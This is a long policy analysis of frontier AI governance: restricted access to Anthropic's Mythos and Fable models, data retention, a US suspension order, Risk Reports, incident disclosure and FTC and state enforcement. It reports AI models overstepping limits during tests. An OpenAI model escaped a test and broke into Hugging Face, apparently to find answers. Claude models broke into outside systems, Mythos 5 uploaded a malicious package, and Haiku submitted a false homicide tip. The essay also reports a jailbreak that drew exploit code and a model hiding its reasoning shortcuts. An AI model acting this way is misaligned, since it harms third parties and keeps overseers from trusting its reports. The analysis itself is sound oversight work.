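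But early access to a model for security work can also give companies a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products, and they could use Mythos Preview to improve their defences months before a competing start-up could apply for access. Anthropic also had very different commercial relations with the companies it was choosing among. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, sell Claude through their cloud services. The launch list includes Google, which builds its own frontier models, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic was trying to exclude its rivals. The list does favour large companies, and there is an innocent reason for that, since they maintain much of the software everyone uses, but their smaller competitors still lose ground.

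Anthropic also competes in the security market. When it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, it gave its own product an ability that other security companies could offer only with its permission. Limiting customers to patches and scan results reduced the danger and also gave them a reason to buy Anthropic's product.

Some small organisations have a stronger case for access than others. A village clinic rarely writes software, so it probably gains more from repairs by its suppliers than from using Mythos itself. A small company that has written its own booking system gets no such help, because nobody else is responsible for that code. An independent researcher might find flaws that a product's maker would rather not look for, which is a good reason to include people who don't work for vendors.

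Other countries have a stronger complaint. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, described the first release as limited to a few major technology companies. Most of the named partners were American. The June expansion helped, but measuring importance by the number of people an attack could affect favours large countries. Norway has fewer than six million people, so an attack on a system that serves only Norwegians could never affect close to 100 million people, even if it closed every hospital in the country. Anthropic's ownership rule also bars Chinese-owned companies from applying.

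All of these complaints are worse because the seller chooses who gets access. It may favour a large customer over an equally deserving stranger without noticing. The US government's involvement is a check on this, but a foreign company has little reason to think that Washington will weigh its interests equally. Still, nobody else had a procedure ready in April, and if Anthropic had waited for one, defenders would have lost part of their head start. That is a better excuse for selecting informally for a few weeks than for several months.

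### Thirty days of customers' data

Anthropic made access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 conditional on keeping every prompt and answer for at least 30 days. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their data. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* told clients that the rule overrode earlier agreements. Those agreements still applied to older models, so customers could refuse the new terms, but only by going without the new models.

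Some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. An espionage campaign may also consist of steps that each look harmless. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data it retained, allowed only a small group of reviewers to read flagged conversations, and recorded each time they did. But TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reported that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years.

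Microsoft, a Glasswing launch partner, restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the data retention rule. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms also had trouble adopting the new models. A software supplier's worry about hackers doesn't release a law firm from its promise to keep a client's documents confidential. The rule therefore placed a heavy burden on the kinds of organisation that most need protection from attack.

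On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative system that would look for misuse across several interactions without keeping customers' content (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

About two weeks later Anthropic changed course. It had worked with more than 100 customers on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which store the data in a cloud account the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic charges nothing for this, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promises "eligible" customers zero retention until the system is ready.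 Everyone else still has to accept the 30-day rule.

This interim exception weakens the original argument. If Anthropic can safely serve some businesses without keeping their data, it did not need the rule for all of them. Knowing these customers well would not remove the risk, because Anthropic has said that attackers stole business customers' credentials, and retention was supposed to catch people like a thief using a trusted bank's account. Anthropic probably accepted somewhat more risk to keep important customers. That can be reasonable, but small customers deserve the same chance to qualify. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, the exception on Amazon's service runs until 31 December 2026 and covers only internal use. It would therefore not help a start-up that sells a Claude-based product to hospitals.

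### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Customers who had accepted Anthropic's terms still lost access three days after the launch. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

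Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic apologised to customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) but called the directive a misunderstanding. It later reported that every model it tested, including its cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic nonetheless trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

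The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. DW reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its foreign Glasswing partners. So a defender outside the United States could have learned of serious flaws in its systems and then lost the tool it was using to repair them.

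Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawsuits, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and called it "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion sued the government rather than Anthropic, which fits the fact that the government made the decision.

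Anthropic could not warn customers in advance because it had no warning itself. It then owed them a prompt explanation, which it published the same day. But it could have done more beforehand to keep customers' products running. Its other models stayed available throughout, so a customer whose software switched automatically to Opus 4.8 would have had a worse service for 18 days, while a customer without a substitute might have had no service at all. A developer that sells a model it considers unusually dangerous should expect that a government might restrict it, and should help customers choose and test a substitute before they depend on the model.

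A developer should also be able to restrict only part of its service. Anthropic could not tell which users the order covered, so it also cut off American users who were not covered. That is understandable the first time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would be intrusive, and many people would object to showing a passport to use a chatbot. But business customers could choose to verify their staff's nationality in return for a better chance of keeping the service.

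A company should not keep money for a service it did not provide, whoever is at fault. Customers who pay per request paid nothing for Fable 5 while it was off, but subscribers are a harder case. Anthropic had promised to include Fable 5 in their plans for 14 days, from 9 to 22 June. They got a little over three days before the order and, under the terms announced on 30 June, seven more afterwards, for up to half of their weekly usage. Restoring all 14 days would have been fairer, although probably few people had subscribed only for a two-week offer.

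It seems excessive to make Anthropic compensate customers for business they lost because of a government order it opposed. Commercial contracts also commonly excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from performing. Anthropic would owe more if its own carelessness had caused the order, but the evidence for that is weak. It had warned at launch that some bypasses were probably unavoidable, and this one revealed nothing that other models could not do. Legion also chose to rely on a model that had been on sale for three days. Customers could fairly expect Anthropic to have a plan if a similar order came now.

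### What a fair procedure would contain

Anthropic objected to the order, saying that a government process for blocking models should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The same standard can reasonably apply to a developer that blocks most people from using a model.

The developer should first publish what the model can do that existing models can't, and let outsiders check the claim. For Mythos Preview, this would have meant measuring its ability to exploit vulnerabilities separately from its ability to find them, as Epoch did, and testing rival models under the same conditions. These outsiders should include people who doubt that the model is dangerous. If they find that anyone can buy the same ability elsewhere, the restriction protects little and should end.

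The developer should then rank applicants by how much protection their access would add, which depends on more than their size. Suppose a cloud company has 300 million users and would find 90% of its serious flaws without Mythos, while a volunteer project has 100 million users and would find 40%. If Mythos found all the rest, the gain would be 10 percentage points for the company and 60 for the project. Multiplying each gain by the number of users makes the project's claim twice as strong. Real estimates would be much rougher, but even a rough one would keep the developer from assuming that the most famous applicant is the most important.

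Finding flaws is also useless if nobody repairs them. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws is now the main bottleneck. It has offered $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source projects, which should be useful, but an exhausted volunteer may need a paid colleague more than another list of bugs. Ranking applicants only by how many people they protect would always put hospitals, small countries and independent researchers last, so some places should go to them anyway. If there isn't room for all the applicants with equally good claims, a lottery would be fairer than letting a sales team choose.

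The people who decide who gets access should not be responsible for sales, and at least some should come from outside the company. The developer could publish how many applicants it accepted and rejected by sector, country and size, and how many of them were its investors, cloud partners or competitors. Publishing every recipient's name might help thieves choose targets. A rejected applicant should get a reason and, within a fixed time, a review by someone who did not make the first decision. Reapplying after seven days mainly helps applicants who forgot a document, not those whom the reviewer misjudged. In an emergency the developer could skip some of these steps if it reviewed its choices within, say, 60 days.

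Conditions such as data retention should go through the same process. The developer should explain why a less intrusive rule would not work and offer any exemption on published terms. The restriction itself should have an expiry date, and the developer must justify any extension. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards removed. A rule that covered only Mythos models would by then have left out the higher-scoring model. Anthropic's verification programme sensibly covers both, and it covered earlier Opus models before it covered any Mythos model.

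## What must a developer tell the public about risks and incidents?

A developer asks people to take its word about a model's risks, whether it withholds the model as dangerous or sells it as safe enough. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, accepted a duty to support such judgements when she wrote in the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work".

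A developer might owe the public three things: its assessment of how dangerous its models are, prompt notice when something goes wrong, and its reasons for going ahead despite the danger. Legislators and researchers need the assessment so that they can check it. If a model breaks into a company's server, the company needs notice within hours so that it can change its passwords, and a thorough report six months later is no substitute. The reasons matter to everyone exposed to the risk, because the developer chose it for them. A developer can provide one and hold back the others, for example by publishing test results without explaining why it thought them good enough. Recent statutes impose some reporting duties, but the rest are moral duties or commitments that developers have made themselves.

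### What a Risk Report contains

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports when it dropped its promise to pause, partly to make up for the change. The first appeared in February 2026 and the second in August, within its schedule of one every three to six months.

Under the July 2026 version of the RSP, Anthropic must explain in each report which catastrophic risks it considered, what its tests showed about each model, and how well its safeguards work. It must estimate the remaining risk, both for each danger and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and if so why. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and defends its own decision partly by pointing to other developers, it must compare its precautions with theirs and describe what it has done to press for regulation. It must also report where its practices departed from those it described last time and which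 of its safety goals it missed.

Anthropic has used the reports to admit uncertainty. In the August edition, it listed ways its conclusions about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) might be wrong, including that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes. But the reports leave out some dangers. Anthropic explained in February that it concentrates on a few especially important catastrophic risks, and hacking is not one of its main categories. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found that odd, and it looks odder now that Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations' computers over the summer.

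The reports cover every model publicly released up to a coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. For the August report, that date was 15 July. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

Models that Anthropic keeps for itself are harder for outsiders to learn about. One example is Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in August. thezvi notes that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic must include an internal model in its reports if it uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or if it decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal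 model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public.

But only misalignment and automated research now count as risks for this purpose. Under version 3.0, Anthropic also counted the risk that an internal model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The narrower rule makes sense if only trusted staff can use internal models, but that has not always been true at Anthropic.

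### Redactions and outside review

Anthropic may remove material from the public version of its report for reasons that include obeying the law, protecting trade secrets, preventing harm and protecting people's privacy. It now promises to acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason, which it did not promise in version 3.0. In February it promised the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but it now promises that version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest.

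Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if two conditions are both met. First, the report must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded is "highly capable", meaning that it has crossed the RSP's threshold for automated AI research. Second, the redactions must be so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic is right. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the redactions are this extensive. Anthropic could therefore redact a report heavily without a mandatory review if it had not concluded that any model in the report was highly capable.

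The Trust can also request a review, a power Anthropic gave it in April 2026. According to thezvi, it had not requested one for the August report.

Anthropic has nevertheless sought more review than its policy requires, mostly from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR examined the February report's section on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explained that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Anthropic's models, so Anthropic had based its finding of very low risk mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. These staff know the work well and can give useful evidence, but they are judging their employer's product. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report after the review, which suggests that outside criticism can improve these documents.

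METR's reviewers had very different access to the two parts of the August report that they examined. For one part, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, but did neither. The power to veto is a serious weakness even if the company never uses it, because the public can't tell whether a company suppressed a review or never commissioned one.

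Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider's doubt does not trigger a mandatory review, because the policy depends on what Anthropic concludes.

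METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1. A review this late can improve the next report, but it comes too late for anyone to use it to object to the decisions in this one.

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the August section on misalignment, with access to internal messages and code. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model finished in 24 minutes. The model judged the section honest but found one passage more reassuring than the facts supported. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that criticism, but a company's own product is not an independent reviewer.

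### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI and Google publish safety information mainly when they release a new model, in system cards and similar documents. These describe the model customers are buying, but they don't regularly cover how much risk the company as a whole is creating or which models it is running in-house. GovAI wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed, or covered internal models, in the structured way Anthropic had promised.

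Both companies also publish revealing information outside that routine. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google admitted that it had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then left more of its shortcuts unmentioned. These disclosures are as candid as much of what Anthropic publishes, but a fixed schedule has the advantage of requiring a company to report even in a bad quarter, when it would rather not.

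### Eleven months without a classifier

A company can report only what it knows. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors rate Claude's answers, from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody was alerted.

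Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. Clubic reports that the model flagged 1,197 exchanges. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a few could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic seems to have been lucky, because many of the firms that hired the contractors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated criminal.

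The February Risk Report and version 3.0 of the RSP both came out while the classifiers were still off. In the RSP, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections, including classifiers. There is no sign that it was lying. But an outside expert could have read both documents closely and found nothing wrong, because the people who wrote them did not know the classifiers were off.

A simple inspection might have solved this problem, but better reports would not have. An inspector could send a harmless test request through every route by which people reach a model, and check whether it triggers the classifier as it should. Contractors also use models before the public can, so Anthropic has good reason to count chemical and biological risks again as grounds for reporting on internal models.

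### Who heard about the incidents, and when

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the model spent five days breaking into outside computers, apparently to find the answers to the test. The break-in happened around mid-July, so the public seems to have heard about it fairly soon.

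The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It began on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. On 30 July it announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and, as Fortune (2026) reported, found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. Claude had then gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) did not name the organisations because Anthropic had not. Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April, about three months before it noticed them, and told the public a week after it began its review.

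In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident after searching 481 million transcripts. It said it had notified everyone affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Notification was particularly important in the case that worried Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. SecurityWeek reports that 15 third parties installed the package. They had no other obvious way to learn that it came from an AI test.

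OpenAI made another disclosure in September, covering six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). By then, people were also worried about AI agents interfering with US government websites.

Anthropic's next account, on 9 October, covered such sites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and accessed public data without paying the required fee. Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It judged that the practical effects were minimal and that these cases were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

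One of these incidents still caused an outcry. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip from an imaginary person who recalled seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to log in or enter personal data but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

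Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, two days before it told the public. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the police as calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of that delay was in detection, since Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it to the police.

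The 72 days were mainly a failure of monitoring. A company can't report an incident it hasn't detected, but it can be at fault for not looking, especially when it sends a model to strangers' websites. Anthropic may have needed some of the nine days to confirm what had happened, but it should have given notice sooner. A short call on the first day would have let the police make sure that no detective was following a false lead. For comparison, European privacy law generally gives companies 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to a regulator.

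A developer should tell affected parties about an incident before it tells the public and before it finishes investigating. The public can wait a little longer for a fuller account, as long as the developer doesn't use the investigation as a reason to delay indefinitely. If many unidentified people may be in danger, as with a malicious package anyone can download, the developer should warn the public first, because no other notice will reach them all.

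Early accounts also need to say what the developer does not yet know. Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfigured test "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that it later retreated from this claim. The test was misconfigured, since Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access when they did. But a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos 5 recognised that uploading the package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that they were not. Anthropic could have reported the misconfiguration at once and said that it was still investigating the model's behaviour.

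The same letter objects that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. thezvi makes a similar objection, though he wrongly treats all 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed as runs with open internet access. The objection holds without that figure, since Anthropic started looking only because a competitor had disclosed a similar failure.

### What a developer may withhold

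Some secrecy protects the public. Anthropic withheld the names of most organisations in its October account at their request, to protect their systems. A university that has just learned of a flaw in its server shouldn't have to announce it before fixing it. Victims can also choose to speak, as the Philadelphia police did. Because this secrecy is meant to protect the victim, a developer should not use it to hide its own part in the incident.

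It is harder to decide what to tell the public about a dangerous discovery. On 5 December 2026, in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

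Withholding the methods is easy to defend because replacing cryptography takes years, and an attacker who learned the methods today could use them against everyone who had not finished. Five days earlier, Anthropic had published a new attack on some lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers found that this attack did not break the US standards, so publishing it helped researchers without exposing people in the same way. Anthropic appears to have treated the two discoveries differently because one was more dangerous, which is the right reason.

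Withholding the names of the algorithms does more harm. A bank that doesn't know whether it relies on a weakened algorithm can't tell how urgently to act, and a vague warning can alarm people about safe systems. But if the Companies published the names, skilled attackers would know where to look. The companies reduced the harm by telling everyone which newer standards were unaffected, so a cautious bank at least knows what to move to.

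Telling a government first is reasonable when it can organise the fix, but people everywhere use the same cryptography. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the US government, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), so Washington had some control over when an ally heard. The US National Security Agency also gathers foreign intelligence, which gives it a reason to want some weaknesses left unfixed. A developer that tells one government first should therefore set a date by which it will tell the people who maintain the affected software, wherever they are. It should also publish at least the names of the algorithms once most users have had time to switch.

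The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement supports her view, because if two companies made such discoveries separately, a third group may do so too and may not announce them. Secrecy can allow time for repairs, but it stops protecting people if nobody makes them.

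None of this justifies hiding that a danger exists. A developer can withhold a method and still disclose roughly how serious the problem is, what people should do about it and which outside experts have checked the claim.

### Does punishing disclosure teach silence?

If Anthropic had kept quiet about the Philadelphia tip, probably nobody would have found out, because the model had left the name and contact fields blank and the message was among the spam. Anthropic reported it and received bad publicity worldwide. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, an AI safety nonprofit filed a lawsuit against it, which OpenAI calls meritless. The Federal Trade Commission has since subpoenaed both companies. Executives at a less open company could reasonably conclude that they should search their own logs less carefully.

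O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* gives an older example of this reasoning. Its author was an intern at Bell Labs in 1977, when someone there worked out how to count the coins people had put into pay phones for calls that never went through. The telephone company owed that money to callers it could not identify, and in most states it would have had to pay the state instead. The manager immediately told the group that the conversation had never happened. The silence came from fear of liability, but it also let the company avoid a debt it owed, so forgiving every company that confesses can't be the whole solution.

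Disclosure can change a developer's conduct even without a penalty. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to examine its own tests within two days, and the cases it found might otherwise have stayed hidden. But Anthropic's first response was narrow. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations in July, but *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic ended the automated test behind the Philadelphia tip only after discovering the tip in late September. It then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

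Risk Reports have a similar weakness. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, but Axios reported that the company was not broadly slowing development. That may have been the right decision at that level of risk, but GovAI expects that even a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would cause much less reaction than breaking a promise to pause would have. If so, a developer could keep disclosing increases in risk without slowing down, and the public would know about the danger but have no way to reduce it.

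Both arguments are partly right, and they conflict less if penalties depend on what the developer did wrong rather than on how much it revealed. American aviation works roughly this way. Pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI developer that finds its own mistake, tells the people affected within days and fixes the cause should be penalized less than one whose victims discover the mistake. It should still compensate anyone it harmed. If the same failure happens again, the earlier disclosure should count against the developer, because it already knew about the problem.

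Leniency of this kind works only if companies that hide incidents risk being caught, because a company that expects never to be caught gains nothing by confessing, however mild the penalty. Outsiders therefore need to be able to inspect the logs. Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate the 2026 break-ins, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Investigating after a disclosure is useful, but similar access on unannounced dates at every frontier developer would better protect companies that report their failures from competitors that don't look for theirs.

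## How can governments enforce safety commitments?

METR can read Anthropic's records of the 2026 break-ins because Anthropic agreed to let it. A government can demand records from a company that refuses to share them, and it can sue if the records show that the company misled people. The main American law for this is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The law doesn't require a company to promise anything about safety, but it does hold the company responsible for what it says.

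### Deceptive and unfair practices

In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC explained that it must show three things to prove deception:

1. The company made a representation to consumers, or left out a fact they needed to understand what it did say.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers who were behaving reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or how they used it.

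The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. It judges the overall impression, so a headline can be misleading even if the small print is correct. But it generally ignores puffery, the boasts and opinions that buyers don't take literally and nobody can test.

A practice can be unfair even if the company has said nothing false. To be unfair, it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC distinguished unfairness from deception in a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel when a driver opened the tank. It found that the company's silence about this rare danger was not deceptive, but that its failure to warn farmers properly was unfair.

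Both tests protect consumers, who can include small businesses. They give much less protection to a rival that loses access to a model, or to a stranger whose server a model breaks into.

### A slogan, a pledge and a hidden limit

Anthropic's slogan about putting safety at the frontier is probably puffery, which is praise too vague to be legally deceptive, and so is almost any claim to be "safety-first". A company loses this protection when it adds factual claims that someone can check. Volvo's general reputation for safety would be hard to litigate, but in the early 1990s the FTC acted against the company over an advertisement in which a giant truck crushed every car in a row except the Volvo. The people who staged it had reinforced the Volvo's roof. A developer that rigged a safety test and advertised the result would be open to similar action.

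Anthropic's old promise to pause was specific enough to count as a representation. But a promise is deceptive mainly if the company does not mean it, or keeps advertising it after deciding otherwise. Anthropic had openly reserved the right to revise its policy, and there is no good evidence that it was insincere in 2023. The FTC would have a better case about the period after October 2024, when Anthropic still presented the policy as a firm commitment but had put a broad exception in a footnote.

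Even then, the pledge might not be material. Someone choosing a coding assistant probably cares more about price and performance than about what the developer would do with a future model. The FTC would need evidence that the pledge won customers, for example from Anthropic's sales documents.

The FTC has been stricter about promises on personal data. In 2004 Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, settled charges that it had rented out customers' information after promising not to, then applied a rewritten privacy policy to data it already held. Those customers could not take back the data they had handed over. Most of Anthropic's customers gave up nothing like that in return for the promise to pause, and they could stop paying when the promise ended.

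The hidden limit on Fable 5 comes closest to deception. At launch, Anthropic claimed that the model performed as well as Mythos 5 whenever no fallback occurred, which was untrue for anyone under the limit. Performance is material because it was the reason to pay more for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8. Anthropic could answer that it disclosed the limit in the system card and that AI engineers read system cards. The FTC considers a claim's intended audience, but this claim was aimed at everyone, and a reasonable buyer does not search a system card for exceptions to a launch announcement.

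The FTC would still probably not act, because the limit was narrow and Anthropic quickly agreed to make it visible. The case would have been much stronger if Anthropic had kept the limit secret for a year. Unfairness would be harder to prove than deception. Customers could not avoid a limit they couldn't see, but a few bad answers are not a substantial injury unless they waste a lot of someone's work.

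The FTC has recently shown interest in a similar practice, personalising prices without disclosing it. *Let's Try This Again* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, describes a proposed policy under which this could violate Section 5 of the FTC Act. A hidden limit varies the product instead of the price, but it leaves customers equally unable to compare offers.

If the FTC won such a case, it would usually obtain an order rather than a large fine. These orders often last 20 years, and the FTC can seek penalties from a company that disobeys one. It generally cannot impose penalties for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not recover customers' money under the provision it had usually relied on. An order could still help if it required a developer to hire an outsider to check its safety claims.

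### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed this on 30 September. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency would not give details or say whether it had found any violations. In mid-October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. The agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

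Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also asked for marketing materials. That suggests the FTC is considering whether the companies deceived customers, which would require comparing what they told customers with what they knew. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* says each demand was 50 pages long. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic and people at other AI companies.

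By early December the FTC had announced no charges against either company. It may never do so, since many investigations end without a case.

The agency is also less independent of the White House than it used to be. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party. Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reports that President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in 2025 and that the two current members are Republicans. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to a White House task force on AI that seems more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. But the agency has opened the most important federal investigation of these companies so far, so it is too early to assume that it will go easy on them.

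### Suits by the states

State attorneys general can sue AI developers over safety claims without waiting for the federal government to act. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under their own consumer-protection laws. Most of their allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on users, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm. But Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the states also accuse the company of misleading people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI would have trouble defending a claim about its testing as puffery, because the claim is factual.

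OpenAI responded to the states' lawsuit by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. In KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI wanted policies that applied to the whole industry, "not just one company". The timing may also help OpenAI, because it introduced a version for teenagers in August and all of the alleged harm may have happened before then. Later improvements do not excuse earlier deception, but they could affect what a court orders.

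The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties and changes to its safety practices. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also asks the court to restrict advanced testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has added safeguards. If the court agreed, a judge in Little Rock would be making AI policy for the whole world, and a consumer-protection statute may be too narrow a basis for that.

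Some of the suits also claim public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something everyone is entitled to, such as health or safety, so a state can use the claim to protect people who never bought the product. Courts disagree about how broadly the claim applies. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

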